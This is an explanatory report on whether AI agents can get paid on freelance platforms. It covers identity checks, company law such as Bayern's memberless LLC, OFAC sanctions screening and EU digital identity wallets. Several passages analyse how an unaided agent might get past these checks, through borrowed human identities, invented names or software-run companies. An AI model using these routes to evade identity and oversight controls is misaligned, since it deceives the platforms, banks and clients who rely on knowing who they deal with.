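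The law mostly places identity checks on the companies that issue or exchange tokens, not on the wallet itself. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 makes stablecoin issuers subject to money-laundering law, including a duty to identify their customers. It takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. But someone who receives a token from another holder may never deal with the issuer. The check is more likely to come when the recipient exchanges the token for dollars, because a business that offers this exchange has to register as a money transmitter and verify its customers.

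Since the end of 2024, crypto companies in the EU have had to record the names of the sender and recipient of every transfer, whatever the amount. If the recipient controls the wallet directly, no second company confirms the recipient's name, so the sending company could have a name on file that nobody has verified.

A platform that paid in stablecoins could, if it chose to, pay an AI agent acting without human help more easily than one that pays into bank accounts. But tax law may require the platform to collect the seller's details however it pays, and a platform that already checks identity before the first sale could keep doing so.

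### Payment products for AI agents

Most of the products that payment companies released for AI agents in 2025 help agents spend money. In April, Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that lets a cardholder authorise an agent to pay with a token, a code that stands in for the card number. The cardholder's bank has already identified the cardholder, and the agent pays under that identity within limits the cardholder sets.

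Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses digitally signed instructions to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. It, too, is designed to show a shop that a real customer approved the purchase. None of this gives an agent an account that can receive $450 for a website.

Coinbase's x402, released in May 2025, is the main exception. It lets one program charge another for a service over the web and receive stablecoins in a wallet. An agent could use it to sell data or computing work without a bank account to buyers who pay that way, which supports Armstrong's argument that agents should use crypto wallets.

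x402 doesn't help with a job on Upwork, where the client pays by card and the platform pays into a named account. To move x402 earnings into a bank, an agent would also have to use an exchange, which would require a named customer. The agents most likely to do well with such products are supervised ones, whose owners can use an exchange in their own names.

### The Mechanical Turk suspensions of 2024

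Payment firms can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. From 16 May 2024, some American workers on Mechanical Turk found they could no longer work, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*. They learned from messages that Amazon had suspended their Amazon Payments accounts and that they couldn't use Mechanical Turk until those accounts were in good standing again.

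A larger wave followed in late August. Turkopticon's organisers posted a form on 25 August to count the cases, and it drew about 150 reports within a few days and 305 by the end of the first week of September. When Computer Weekly published its article, the organisers could confirm that 146 workers, just under half, had their accounts back.

Amazon disputed this account. A spokesperson said the problem had affected a "relatively small subset" of workers and the company had fully resolved it. Amazon also called the reinstatement figures inaccurate and said the problem had begun later than the reported dates suggest, but declined to clarify the timeline. The 305 reports came from workers who had heard of the form, so they don't show how many people lost access in total.

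Nobody outside Amazon seems to know the cause. The workers compared their cases, found no shared task or bank that could explain them, and suspected a glitch in the payment system. (After an earlier round of suspensions in January, workers who met to discuss it had traced the problem to one task within half an hour.) The episode is therefore weak evidence about how often identity checks reject honest people, but better evidence of what happens when a platform makes permission to work depend on a payment account.

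The workers couldn't earn anything while they were locked out. One 68-year-old man, whose main income came from Mechanical Turk, couldn't buy food or pay rent. Yet the suspended workers could still shop on Amazon's website, which suggests that Amazon had not concluded they were dangerous customers in general.

Amazon's customer service advised some of these workers to open a new account, although Mechanical Turk's terms allowed only one. Two who did so later lost the new accounts as well. Even those who kept a new account would have lost the qualifications they had built up, and with them access to better-paid tasks.

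Turkopticon had described a similar problem a year earlier. Amazon's software flagged a woman's account after she and her son worked over the same home network, and she couldn't access her earnings for two weeks. Amazon didn't answer her appeal, and it reviewed the case and admitted a mistake only after Turkopticon took it up.

A new AI agent with no savings at stake could abandon a frozen account and try elsewhere, but a worker with years of good ratings would have to start again. Upwork advises its sellers to set up a second withdrawal method in case the first becomes unavailable. A second method would not have helped the Mechanical Turk workers, because Amazon required them to have an Amazon Payments account in good standing to work at all.

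## Whether a company can hold the account in place of a person

Banks, payout companies and freelance platforms also accept companies as customers. A company is a legal person that can have its own name, tax number and bank account, all of which an AI agent lacks. A platform cannot verify a company by comparing a face with a passport. Fiverr, for example, asks a registered business for company details instead of a selfie.

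An agent that controlled a company might therefore get paid in the company's name. But the people who own and run a company usually have to identify themselves at some point. Legal scholars disagree about whether software could run an American company that has no human owners or managers.

### Contracts that software makes

A client who hires an AI agent to build a website needs someone who can be held to the agreement. American states dealt with part of this problem long before today's AI models, because businesses were already using programs to take orders. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic contracts and signatures, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

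Section 14 of the model law covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that the program will then complete the deal. So if a seller's program accepts a client's offer while the seller is asleep, the seller and the client may well have a valid contract.

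The program doesn't become a party to that contract. Section 14 refers to the electronic agents "of the parties", so the contract binds the person who uses the program. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, explicitly requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person the contract is supposed to bind.

That person can be a company. An unaided agent that promised to build a website would leave the client with nobody on the other side of the agreement, but an agent acting for a company would bind the company. Contract law is therefore not much of an obstacle once a company exists. (Upwork's own rules are stricter, since a user has to log in to accept an offer.)

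### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, asked whether the company could do without people too. Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank, and in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) proposed giving such software a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a flexible type of American company whose owners, called members, don't normally have to pay its debts themselves.

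Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. A person, the founder, registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs how it runs. The agreement commits the company to whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
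4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

If this works, the company is a legal person that does what the software decides, so the software can in effect own property, make contracts and go to court without being a legal person itself. The state could still regulate or dissolve the company. Someone could also sue the company, which would lose by default if the software could not hire a lawyer.

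Most of the argument is about the fourth step. Under the uniform LLC act, on which many states base their own laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), his short version of the argument, gives a period of 180 days for New York. Virginia's statute has no default time limit. Even after dissolution, a company goes on existing while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years.

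### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer, the main critic of this reading, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute describes when a company without members can carry on.

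Scherer also notes that the uniform act provides for companies managed by members and companies managed by managers, which seems to leave no room for a company managed by neither. Bayern argues that this proves nothing, because the act defines a member-managed company as one that isn't manager-managed. Scherer takes the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a further hint, but this evidence is weak because companies have managed other companies for decades.

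A broader objection is that a court would find a company run by software on nobody's behalf too absurd to accept. Bayern answers with the example of a robot's company that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it and sue. It's hard to say what the neighbours have lost, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. By the time a case reached a judge, the company might also have made thousands of ordinary deals with people who were content with them.

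Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But the provisions he relies on are meant only to let people register a company before it has its first owner. Such a company differs from one that will never have an owner again, and a judge who disliked the result could reject it on that ground.

No American court seems to have decided the question. Bayern's argument requires only one state to accept the arrangement, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that created it. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical exercise in which a law clinic explored whether an AI system could be the managing member of a Wyoming company.

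### Companies with members who have no power

The founder could also avoid the dispute by making sure the company always has members. Bayern suggests two LLCs that own each other. A company could also have 1,000 members who barely know one another and an operating agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Any 11 members could then block a change, and Bayern imagines paying 20 to vote no every time.

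An agent that relies on a human to set up its company could lose its earnings to that person. A founder who stays on as the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take everything the company has earned, just as someone who lends an agent a bank account can keep the payout. Company rules that nobody can easily change would protect the earnings from the founder, but the protection would be weak if the founder could also sign for the company's bank account.

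LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's argument and extends it to partnerships, corporations and most types of company in other countries. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes a narrower view, that current law requires corporations to have human managers but lets other firms have a legal person, such as another company, as manager. LoPucki thinks software could get round a requirement for human directors by hiring people to serve as directors. Professional "nominee" directors already follow a client's instructions for a fee, and the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

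LoPucki regards this as a danger because a company gives software an identity that lets it trade without anyone knowing that it is software. He expects criminal businesses to benefit most, because nobody can imprison a program. Scherer appears to concede that little would stop people from setting up such a company in practice, even if a court would later refuse to recognise it.

### Where a company has to name a human being

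Registering a company is easier than getting it paid. Delaware requires the address of a registered office and the name and address of a registered agent, who receives legal papers for the company. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), Wyoming requires little more than the company's name and its registered agent. The agent can itself be a company that does this for thousands of clients. Delaware also requires an LLC to give its registered agent the name of a human contact, but that person doesn't have to own any of the company.

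The tax number is harder to get. A company needs an employer identification number from the IRS, and its application must name a "responsible party" who owns or effectively controls the company. This must be a human being unless the applicant is a government body. The IRS also doesn't accept a nominee, meaning someone with limited authority who acts for the company for a short time, typically while it is being set up. Bayern's founder fits this description fairly well. If the responsible party changes, the company must tell the IRS within 60 days, but after the fourth step it would have nobody to name.

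A one-person LLC usually can't take its owner's place on the W-9, the tax form that Upwork requires. The IRS normally ignores such a company for income tax, so the form must give the owner's name and tax number, with the company's name on a second line. An LLC can choose to be taxed as a corporation and then use its own name and number. It's unclear how the IRS would classify an LLC with no owner.

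Since 2018 a federal rule has also required banks to identify every person who owns at least 25% of a company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. A company with no members, or with 1,000 small ones, has no 25% owner to report, but it must still name someone who runs it, and the bank must verify that person's identity. This seems to be the requirement that a company controlled only by software would have the most trouble meeting, unless somebody agreed to be named.

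| Step | Can the company's own details suffice? | Human being involved |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an LLC in Delaware | Mostly | A contact for the registered agent |
| Employer identification number | No | The responsible party |
| Form W-9 | Only if the company is taxed separately | The owner of a typical one-person LLC, and whoever signs |
| American bank account | No | One person who runs the company, plus any 25% owners |
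| Fiverr's business verification | Apparently | Possibly none at this step |
| Withdrawal from Upwork to a company account | No | The seller, whom the company's documents may have to name |

Fiverr's check looks the most promising for an agent, but a new seller there still has to meet PayPal's or Payoneer's requirements to withdraw money. Payment firms commonly ask business customers to identify their representative and main owners. Upwork checks the individual members of agencies, so selling through a firm there doesn't remove the need for a person either.

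### Who reports a company's owners to the government

The Corporate Transparency Act, which the US Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control them, to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies created in the United States. Arbel and colleagues found the exemption still in place in January 2026. Certain foreign companies that register to do business in an American state still have to report.

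An LLC from Wyoming or Delaware can therefore exist without any federal record of its owners apart from what it reports to the IRS. LoPucki complained in 2018 that American governments couldn't tell who controlled the companies they created. The exemption leaves much of that problem in place and makes the bank's checks more important.

The European Union still requires companies to give their beneficial owners' details to a national register. Anyone with more than a quarter of the shares normally counts as an owner. If no owner can be found, the register lists the company's senior managers instead. A company run by software would have to name a human manager, even if that manager decided nothing. A bank that takes on the company must also do its own check, so a false entry in the register wouldn't be enough by itself to get a bank account.

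### Bills that deny AI legal personality

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US states that have passed or considered laws denying AI systems consciousness, moral status or legal personality. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

Tennessee has probably banned AI personhood, though sources differ on whether its bill has become law. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the bill passed the state's Senate by 26 to 6 and its House by 93 to 2. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee among four states with a ban. However, The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending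 in June.

The proposals vary in how much they would affect a company. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* would stop government bodies from recognising AI, animals, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personality. According to AI Frontiers, recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also prevent AI from owning property or holding corporate office. The Missouri House's 2025 proposal, *HB 1462*, would exclude AI from the definition of a "person".

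The simpler kind of law wouldn't obviously stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the LLC, and nobody asks the state to recognise the software. A ban on software holding corporate office comes closer to stopping it, but the software in his scheme holds no office. The operating agreement only tells the company to follow the software's output. A court might well decide that this amounts to holding office, but it would have to look beyond the company's formal papers, and operating agreements are usually private.

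### Proposals for companies that AI may run

Arbel and colleagues want the law to allow AI-run companies openly. Their "A-corp" could own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, with AI systems making the decisions. Each A-corp would have a secure digital key, and only an action signed with that key would count as the company's. The AI system in charge could give its helpers narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.

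An A-corp would need human owners, whose names it would disclose publicly. The owners could lose what they had put into the company, but they would not normally lose their other property unless a court found them responsible for the harm. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt the form voluntarily, and they discuss making it compulsory.

On Upwork, an A-corp could in principle use one name on its account, tax form and bank account, so a client who received a faulty website would know whom to sue. The client might still recover little if the company had spent the money. An agent with no human owner couldn't have an A-corp, because A-corps are designed partly to connect each AI system's actions to a person.

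*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* favours allowing AI systems to manage private firms that aren't corporations, within limits. A 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the idea of "electronic persons" liable for damage. Neither idea would give today's agents a way to open an account.

### How much of the human a company replaces

Bayern compared legal personality to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. This limits his argument, since an agent would have to get it from someone who already has it. Even if an agent registered a company with a state under an invented name and without human help, it would still need a responsible party for the IRS and a person for the bank to verify.

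For an agent with a human helper, using a company mostly changes when the helper has to appear. A helper who lends their own Upwork account may have to take another selfie at any time, while one who sets up a company does most of the work at the start. The company's bank account could then receive $450 payments for months without anybody asking for the helper. The agent would need the helper again if the bank reviewed the account or Upwork asked to see the person behind the profile.

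For an honest owner of a supervised agent, a company offers ordinary liability protection. It can keep a $50,000 claim over a badly built online shop from reaching the owner's savings, at least if the owner wasn't personally at fault. The owner still has to go through the identity checks, because the IRS and the bank will ask for the owner's name.

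## Sanctions screening and proof of location

A seller can pass every check of name, face and tax number and still be someone Upwork is not allowed to pay. US sanctions bar American companies from dealing with certain listed people, and with almost anyone in certain places. A platform or payout company must therefore also check whether a seller is on a list and where the seller is.

An AI agent isn't on any sanctions list, and it has no nationality or home. Screening its name would do little to stop it, but asking it to prove where it lives could.

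### Liability without intent

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions. Its main list names the people and organisations, called "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), whose property American companies must freeze. Separate embargoes cover whole territories. Upwork bars anyone living or travelling in Iran, North Korea, Cuba or three Russian-controlled regions of Ukraine, including Crimea. It also bars Cuban nationals, apparently wherever they live.

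OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned person, a standard known as strict liability, as JD Supra's *New OFAC Guidance Raises the Stakes for Crypto Industry* explains. OFAC may reduce the penalty if the company made reasonable checks, according to Hunton's *U.S. Issues Guidance to Companies Warning of Cybersecurity and Sanctions Risks*.

In its annual report for 2025, Upwork tells investors that it may "inadvertently and unknowingly" serve people under sanctions, because its controls have technical limits and users can lie. Amazon Mechanical Turk's terms required workers to declare that neither they nor their banks were under sanctions. Under strict liability, a false declaration presumably wouldn't have protected Amazon by itself.

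### Near matches and false alarms

Name-screening software compares each customer's name with the names on the sanctions list. It scores how similar two names are and flags pairs above a threshold, because looking only for exact matches would miss a listed person who spells their name differently in the Latin alphabet. Staff can then compare other details, such as date of birth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payout company screens a million sellers, 20 of whom are on a sanctions list. Its software flags 95% of the listed sellers and 0.5% of the others. That gives 19 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so only one flagged seller in 264 is on the list. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours. The company could save time by raising the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more of the 20.

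A false match in sanctions screening can lead a company to freeze an honest person's money. OFAC's procedural rules, *31 CFR Part 501*, include a way to unblock property frozen because of mistaken identity or a typing error.

To block a territory, a platform has to know where its users are. A name screen would miss an unlisted programmer in Crimea, with whom Upwork still can't do business, while a location check would miss a listed person living in Paris. OFAC found both kinds of failure at Amazon's shopping sites, which between 2011 and 2018 took orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria and from people on the SDN list. Amazon also took orders from people who worked for the foreign missions of countries such as Iran and North Korea. These employees may be neither on the list nor in the embargoed country.

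### The Payoneer settlement

Payoneer, one of the two companies new Fiverr sellers can use to withdraw money, settled a sanctions case in July 2021. According to OFAC (2021), it processed 2,220 payments between February 2013 and February 2018, worth $793,950.70, in apparent violation of sanctions. Of these, 2,201 were for people in places such as Crimea, Iran, Sudan and Syria, and 19 were for people on the SDN list.

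The average payment was about $358, less than the $450 from a small website. Payoneer made these payments for corporate customers and card-issuing banks, and OFAC doesn't say how many went to freelancers.

Payoneer had banned payments involving sanctioned places since at least June 2015, but its tests and audits didn't show that the rule was failing. The table lists what went wrong alongside the changes Payoneer later reported.

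| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| The filter let close matches to listed names through | Better screening software, with a manual review of every match |
| Payoneer didn't screen the codes that identify banks | It added the codes and the banks' alternative names |
| During backlogs, flagged payments went out without review | It holds them until somebody has looked |
| Payoneer didn't monitor network addresses or flag street addresses in sanctioned places | It screens both, and reviews uploaded identity documents daily |

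Payoneer also replaced its chief compliance officer. The last failure in the table probably mattered most, since 99% of the payments broke rules about places. Payoneer had evidence of location in billing and shipping addresses, network addresses and copies of identity documents, but wasn't using it to stop payments.

The legal maximum penalty was $654,357,316, or about $295,000 per payment. OFAC judged the violations "non-egregious", which brought the starting figure down to $3,849,726. It counted several years of carelessness against Payoneer, and its cooperation and improvements in its favour. The final settlement was $1,385,901.40, 36% of the starting figure but about 1.7 times the value of the payments. A penalty can exceed the money involved partly because OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* treat any transaction below $1,000 as $1,000. (OFAC first announced $1,400,301.40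 for 2,260 violations and later corrected both numbers.)

The case began in 2016, when Payoneer noticed a single payment to a bank in Crimea. It then reviewed the previous five years of transactions, according to Willkie's *New York fines Payoneer for apparent sanctions violations* (2023). In November 2023 New York's financial regulator fined Payoneer another $1.25 million over the same payments, under state law. The two penalties together come to about $1,187 per payment.

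OFAC (2023) also settled with Uphold, a Californian payment company, for $72,230.32 over 152 transactions worth $180,575.80. Some of Uphold's customers had told the company they were in Iran or Cuba. There doesn't seem to be a public OFAC settlement with a freelance platform.

### Evidence of where a seller is

In October 2021 OFAC published sanctions guidance for cryptocurrency companies. According to Kelley Drye's *OFAC Puts Virtual Currency Industry on Notice*, many of the recommendations apply to any company that provides digital services online. Perkins Coie quotes a passage recommending that companies be able to recognise and block IP addresses from sanctioned places. An IP address is the number a computer uses to send and receive data online, and it usually gives a rough location.

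According to Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021), OFAC also suggests that companies look for "improbable logins", such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan, and consider email addresses and transaction details.

Each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
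|---|---|---|
| Passport | Nationality | Where the holder lives |
| Recent bill or bank statement | The address a company has for that person | Whether they are there today |
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Who is using it |
| Device location | Where the phone or computer is | Whose hands it is in |
| Code sent to a phone | That the seller controls the number, which has a country code | Where the phone is |
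| Short video call | A face, at that moment | Usually not the place |

Upwork's annual report for 2018 shows how little blocking IP addresses by country can prove on its own. Upwork said it blocked addresses in North Korea, Syria, Iran and Crimea, and that its systems showed no access from North Korea. It also acknowledged press reports that North Korean operatives had used freelance sites, including Upwork. Both could be true, because the block would not affect North Koreans working from China or Russia, even though sanctions still apply to them.

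The country on an Upwork seller's profile should be one where they are a citizen, a long-term legal resident or a tax resident, regardless of where they are on a given day. If it differs from the country on their identity document, Upwork automatically asks for more proof. A seller who travels constantly and has no permanent residence can use their country of tax residence.

### Upwork's US-only jobs

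A client can limit a job to sellers in the United States. Upwork describes the check for such jobs as proof that the seller is "physically in the U.S.", but it mostly asks for proof of residence.

According to Upwork's *How to verify your location for U.S.-only jobs*, a seller whose identity document comes from outside the United States has to add recent proof of address, which can be a bill, bank statement or property document. Once Upwork has confirmed that they are in the United States, they can keep applying for US-only jobs while they travel. The client and the seller have to decide whether the travel is a problem.

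Every agency member who wants these jobs must also verify their location. When one member applies on behalf of another, both must be verified, so a manager outside the United States can't apply even for a colleague who has passed.

Registering a company doesn't seem to help either. Virag S (2020), an accountant with an Indian passport, a US visa and a Wyoming corporation, asked on Upwork's forum how to verify. Another user replied that Upwork goes by where the seller physically lives, so registering in Wyoming doesn't count. He wasn't speaking for Upwork, but his answer fits its current rules. An AI agent operating through a Wyoming company would have the same problem, and would also have no home elsewhere to use instead.

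### Screening an AI agent

Sanctions screening compares a seller's name with a list of excluded people. An invented seller such as Maria Lindt, of whom the IRS has no record, would pass unless her name happened to resemble one on the list. Name screening is therefore close to useless for detecting an unaided agent, even if the software works perfectly.

Blocking network addresses wouldn't stop an AI agent unless it ran in an embargoed place. An agent on a computer in Frankfurt, for example, has a German network address. Documents are much harder for an agent to obtain, since utility companies don't issue bills to programs. The US-only check would probably stop an unaided agent before it could apply. For jobs open to the whole world, Upwork might not ask the agent for proof of address until it noticed a mismatch or needed the information for regulatory reasons.

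An agent using a borrowed identity passes the name screen if the lender isn't on the sanctions list. For US-only jobs, it also needs a lender who lives in the United States, so it has fewer people to choose from and may have to pay more. A supervised agent's owner can prove their own address.

Supervised agents may make location evidence harder to interpret. When a seller in Nairobi connects an agent to Upwork, the requests may come from an AI company's servers in another country. If the seller then logs in from home to accept an offer, they could appear to have changed countries improbably fast. Upwork can presumably allow for agents that use its approved connection. But sanctions depend on where the seller is, and the server's location doesn't show that.

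Strict liability also gives platforms a reason to care who runs an agent. Hunton notes that the ban on buying from North Korea covers indirect purchases and anyone acting on the country's behalf. If a sanctioned person ran an agent through somebody else's account, the platform could be liable even if none of the names it screened were on a sanctions list.

### Honest sellers in and from embargoed places

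Companies can also exclude more people than the law requires. On a $500 job at a 10% fee, Upwork earns $50. Payoneer's federal settlement came to about $624 per payment. If a violation cost Upwork that much, refusing a doubtful seller would save money only if the chance that the payment broke the rules were above 8%. At the legal maximum of about $295,000, a chance of one in 5,900 would be enough. A cautious compliance officer may well plan for a penalty nearer the maximum.

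The meditation app Insight Timer says in *Countries and Regions with OFAC Sanctions Programs* that it can't process payments to certain countries, including China, Ethiopia and Lebanon, and that it holds the money until sanctions end. But OFAC can have a sanctions programme connected with a country without embargoing the whole country, so it may be lawful to pay most people there.

Crossover, which recruits remote workers, still includes Sudan in its *Restricted Countries*, although the United States lifted its general embargo on Sudan in October 2017. Crossover also excludes Russia and Belarus. Upwork has suspended business in those two countries since May 2022. Two months earlier, it had told users that geographic sanctions covered the Donbas region of Ukraine but didn't stop them from working with people in Russia or Belarus. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard had already stopped serving customers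 in Russia, so paying a Russian seller would have been difficult anyway.

People who have left an embargoed country can still have difficulty working on freelance platforms. Ahmed S (2019) wrote on Upwork's forum that he was a student in Canada with a valid visa and a passport from one of the countries on Upwork's list, and couldn't tell whether he was allowed to work. Upwork's current wording would seem to allow an Iranian in his position to work if he could show that he lived in Canada, but not a Cuban. For refugees, Upwork sometimes accepts a document from the UN refugee agency.

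In *Unsupported Countries and Regions*, Rise, which pays contractors, lists 23 places it doesn't serve but says it can still serve nationals of those places who live elsewhere.

Payoneer's improvements since the settlement may have made life harder for such people. One new rule stops payments when a customer's identification indicates a sanctioned place. Someone who left Iran ten years ago may still have only an Iranian passport, so the rule could delay a lawful payment until staff check where that person lives now.

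## Digital identity wallets and reusable credentials

A platform that receives a picture of a passport has to judge whether the document is genuine. With a digital credential, the issuing authority signs a statement about a person, who keeps it in a phone app called a wallet. The platform then checks the signature instead of a picture.

An AI agent can't sign a statement in a government's name, however good its generated images become, but it could still use a credential someone lent it.

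### How a signed credential works

Suppose a designer in Bucharest wants to prove her name to a freelance platform.

1. The issuer checks her once. According to Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*, Romania plans to do this remotely for people with an electronic identity card, by reading the card's chip and asking for its PIN. People with the older card will have to appear in person.
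2. The issuer writes down her name, date of birth and other details and signs them with a secret key, a very long number that only the issuer has.
3. Her wallet stores the signed details. It also has a secret key of its own, which stays on the phone.
4. The platform asks for her name. She sees who is asking, unlocks the wallet and agrees.
5. The platform checks the issuer's signature with a second, public key. It also sends the phone a random number to sign, which shows that the wallet's own key is there and that nobody has merely copied the file.

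To sign a message *m*, the issuer computes a signature *s* = Sign(secret key, *m*). Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If someone changes one digit of the date of birth in *m*, it returns no.

The designer doesn't have to reveal everything the issuer signed. In one common method, the issuer puts each detail through a one-way function *H* together with its own random number *r*, and signs only the list of results. To reveal her name, the wallet sends the platform the name and its *r*. The platform computes *H*(*r*, name) and checks that the result is on the signed list, but learns nothing about her birthday. Without the random numbers, the platform could find her birthday by trying all 36,500 or so dates in a century until one matched.

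Software that judges a photograph can only estimate whether a card is genuine, and a better image generator can make it wrong more often. A better image generator doesn't help anyone forge a signature. (The chips in passports already work on this principle.)

The platform still relies on the issuer having checked the right person. It also learns only that somebody unlocked the designer's phone, and that person may not be the designer.

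### The EU wallet at the end of 2026

A 2024 law requires every EU country to offer its residents a European Digital Identity Wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet holds documents, is free for individuals, and must meet the highest of the EU's three assurance levels for electronic identification. Under the text on EUR-Lex, companies can also have one. The identity data in a wallet must represent a human being or a legal person, so an AI agent can't have one.

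Most EU countries are late in delivering a wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three that had delivered one and 24 that would miss the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cites a Latvian official who said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline.

The two counts may differ because an app can be available before it has the certification the law requires. In November no national wallet was yet on the European Commission's list of certified wallets, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. Jon Ølnes of Signicat, an identity company, thinks certification could take until late 2027.

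| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Italy, France, Finland | Furthest along in September, adapting existing apps |
| Croatia | Slightly behind them |
| Romania | Beta version due 22 December 2026, public launch 14 January 2027 |
| Germany | Launch on 2 January 2027 |
| Latvia | First half of 2027 |
| Czechia | End of 2027 |
| Sweden | 2028 at the earliest |

The first versions may not do much. *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (Liang, 2026) reports that Germany's wallet will start with around 40 partners, and Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* expects the wallet's functions to be very limited. But the wallets are starting to work with one another. In October, Romania's wallet completed interoperability tests with twelve other countries, so a French platform should eventually be able to check a Romanian seller.

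It may take much longer for most sellers to have a digital identity wallet. The Czech government hopes for more than four million users by 2032, in a country of nearly eleven million, according to Biometric Update's *Wultra-led consortium wins Czech EUDI Wallet concession*.

### Whether freelance platforms must accept it

The law requires three groups to accept the wallet when a user asks to use it. They include public bodies, for online services that require electronic identification, and "very large online platforms" that require users to log in. That designation is for sites with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and no freelance marketplace seems to have received it.

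The third group is private companies, including banks and other financial firms, that must by law or contract use strong authentication, meaning at least two separate proofs such as a password and a phone. They have until 24 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). Small firms are exempt.

In *European Union EUDI wallet harmonizes identification and age gating* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects the wallet to affect everyone obliged to use strong authentication. A freelance platform could therefore be affected if its contract with a payment company requires strong authentication, even if no law requires it for selling logos. A platform that merely chooses to send its users login codes probably wouldn't be.

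Sellers in Europe may therefore first use the wallet with their bank or payout company, which would have to accept it, and only later with the platform. Platforms have a good reason to accept it voluntarily, because the Digital Services Act lets them identify traders by electronic identification instead of a copy of a document. One wallet check could therefore satisfy part of that law.

A platform first has to register in the EU country where it is established, so a company that has European customers but isn't established in a member state can't sign up. That should be easy for Malt, which is French. Upwork would presumably have to act through a European subsidiary.

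### Mobile driving licences in the United States

More than a dozen American states now issue mobile driving licences, which rely on the same kind of signature. Louisiana introduced one in 2018. The first international standard, from 2021, covers showing the phone to somebody in person, such as an airport security officer. A part covering use on websites followed in 2024.

The United States has no national deadline like Europe's, and no federal law requires private companies to accept these licences. NIST has been working with banks on using them to open accounts. If that becomes common, it would strengthen the check that seems hardest for an unaided agent to pass.

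Neither Upwork's nor Fiverr's instructions mention a European digital identity wallet or a mobile driving licence. Fiverr refuses screenshots, so a seller who keeps their ID on a phone still needs the physical card.

### What happens to forged pictures

Signed credentials would make forged ID pictures useless only if platforms stopped accepting pictures. EU law requires that use of the wallet be voluntary, that people without one not be at a disadvantage in the labour market, and that other existing means of identification remain available. A platform in the EU can therefore add the wallet as an option but probably can't stop accepting pictures.

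In the earlier example, 500 of the 100,000 applicants are fake, and the photo check misses 10% of the fake applicants and fails 5% of the honest ones. Suppose 60% of the honest applicants now use a wallet, and all of those wallet users pass.

| | Photo check for everyone | Wallet as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people who send a photo | 99,500 | 39,800 |
| Honest people turned away | 4,975 | 1,990 |
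| Fakes that pass | 50 | 50 |
| Share of fakes among those who fail | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 5 |

The wallet saves about 3,000 honest people from being wrongly rejected. It doesn't directly stop any fakes, because every forger still sends a picture, but it leaves the platform with fewer than half as many pictures to examine. The platform can then check each one more closely, for instance by adding a live video call.

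Where the law allows it, the platform could accept only wallets. This would stop the remaining 50 fakes but would also exclude 39,800 honest people, or about 800 for each fake.

As more honest sellers switched to identity wallets, an AI agent acting alone would find it harder each year to sign up without one. An agent with a willing human helper could sign up with or without a wallet.

### Personhood credentials

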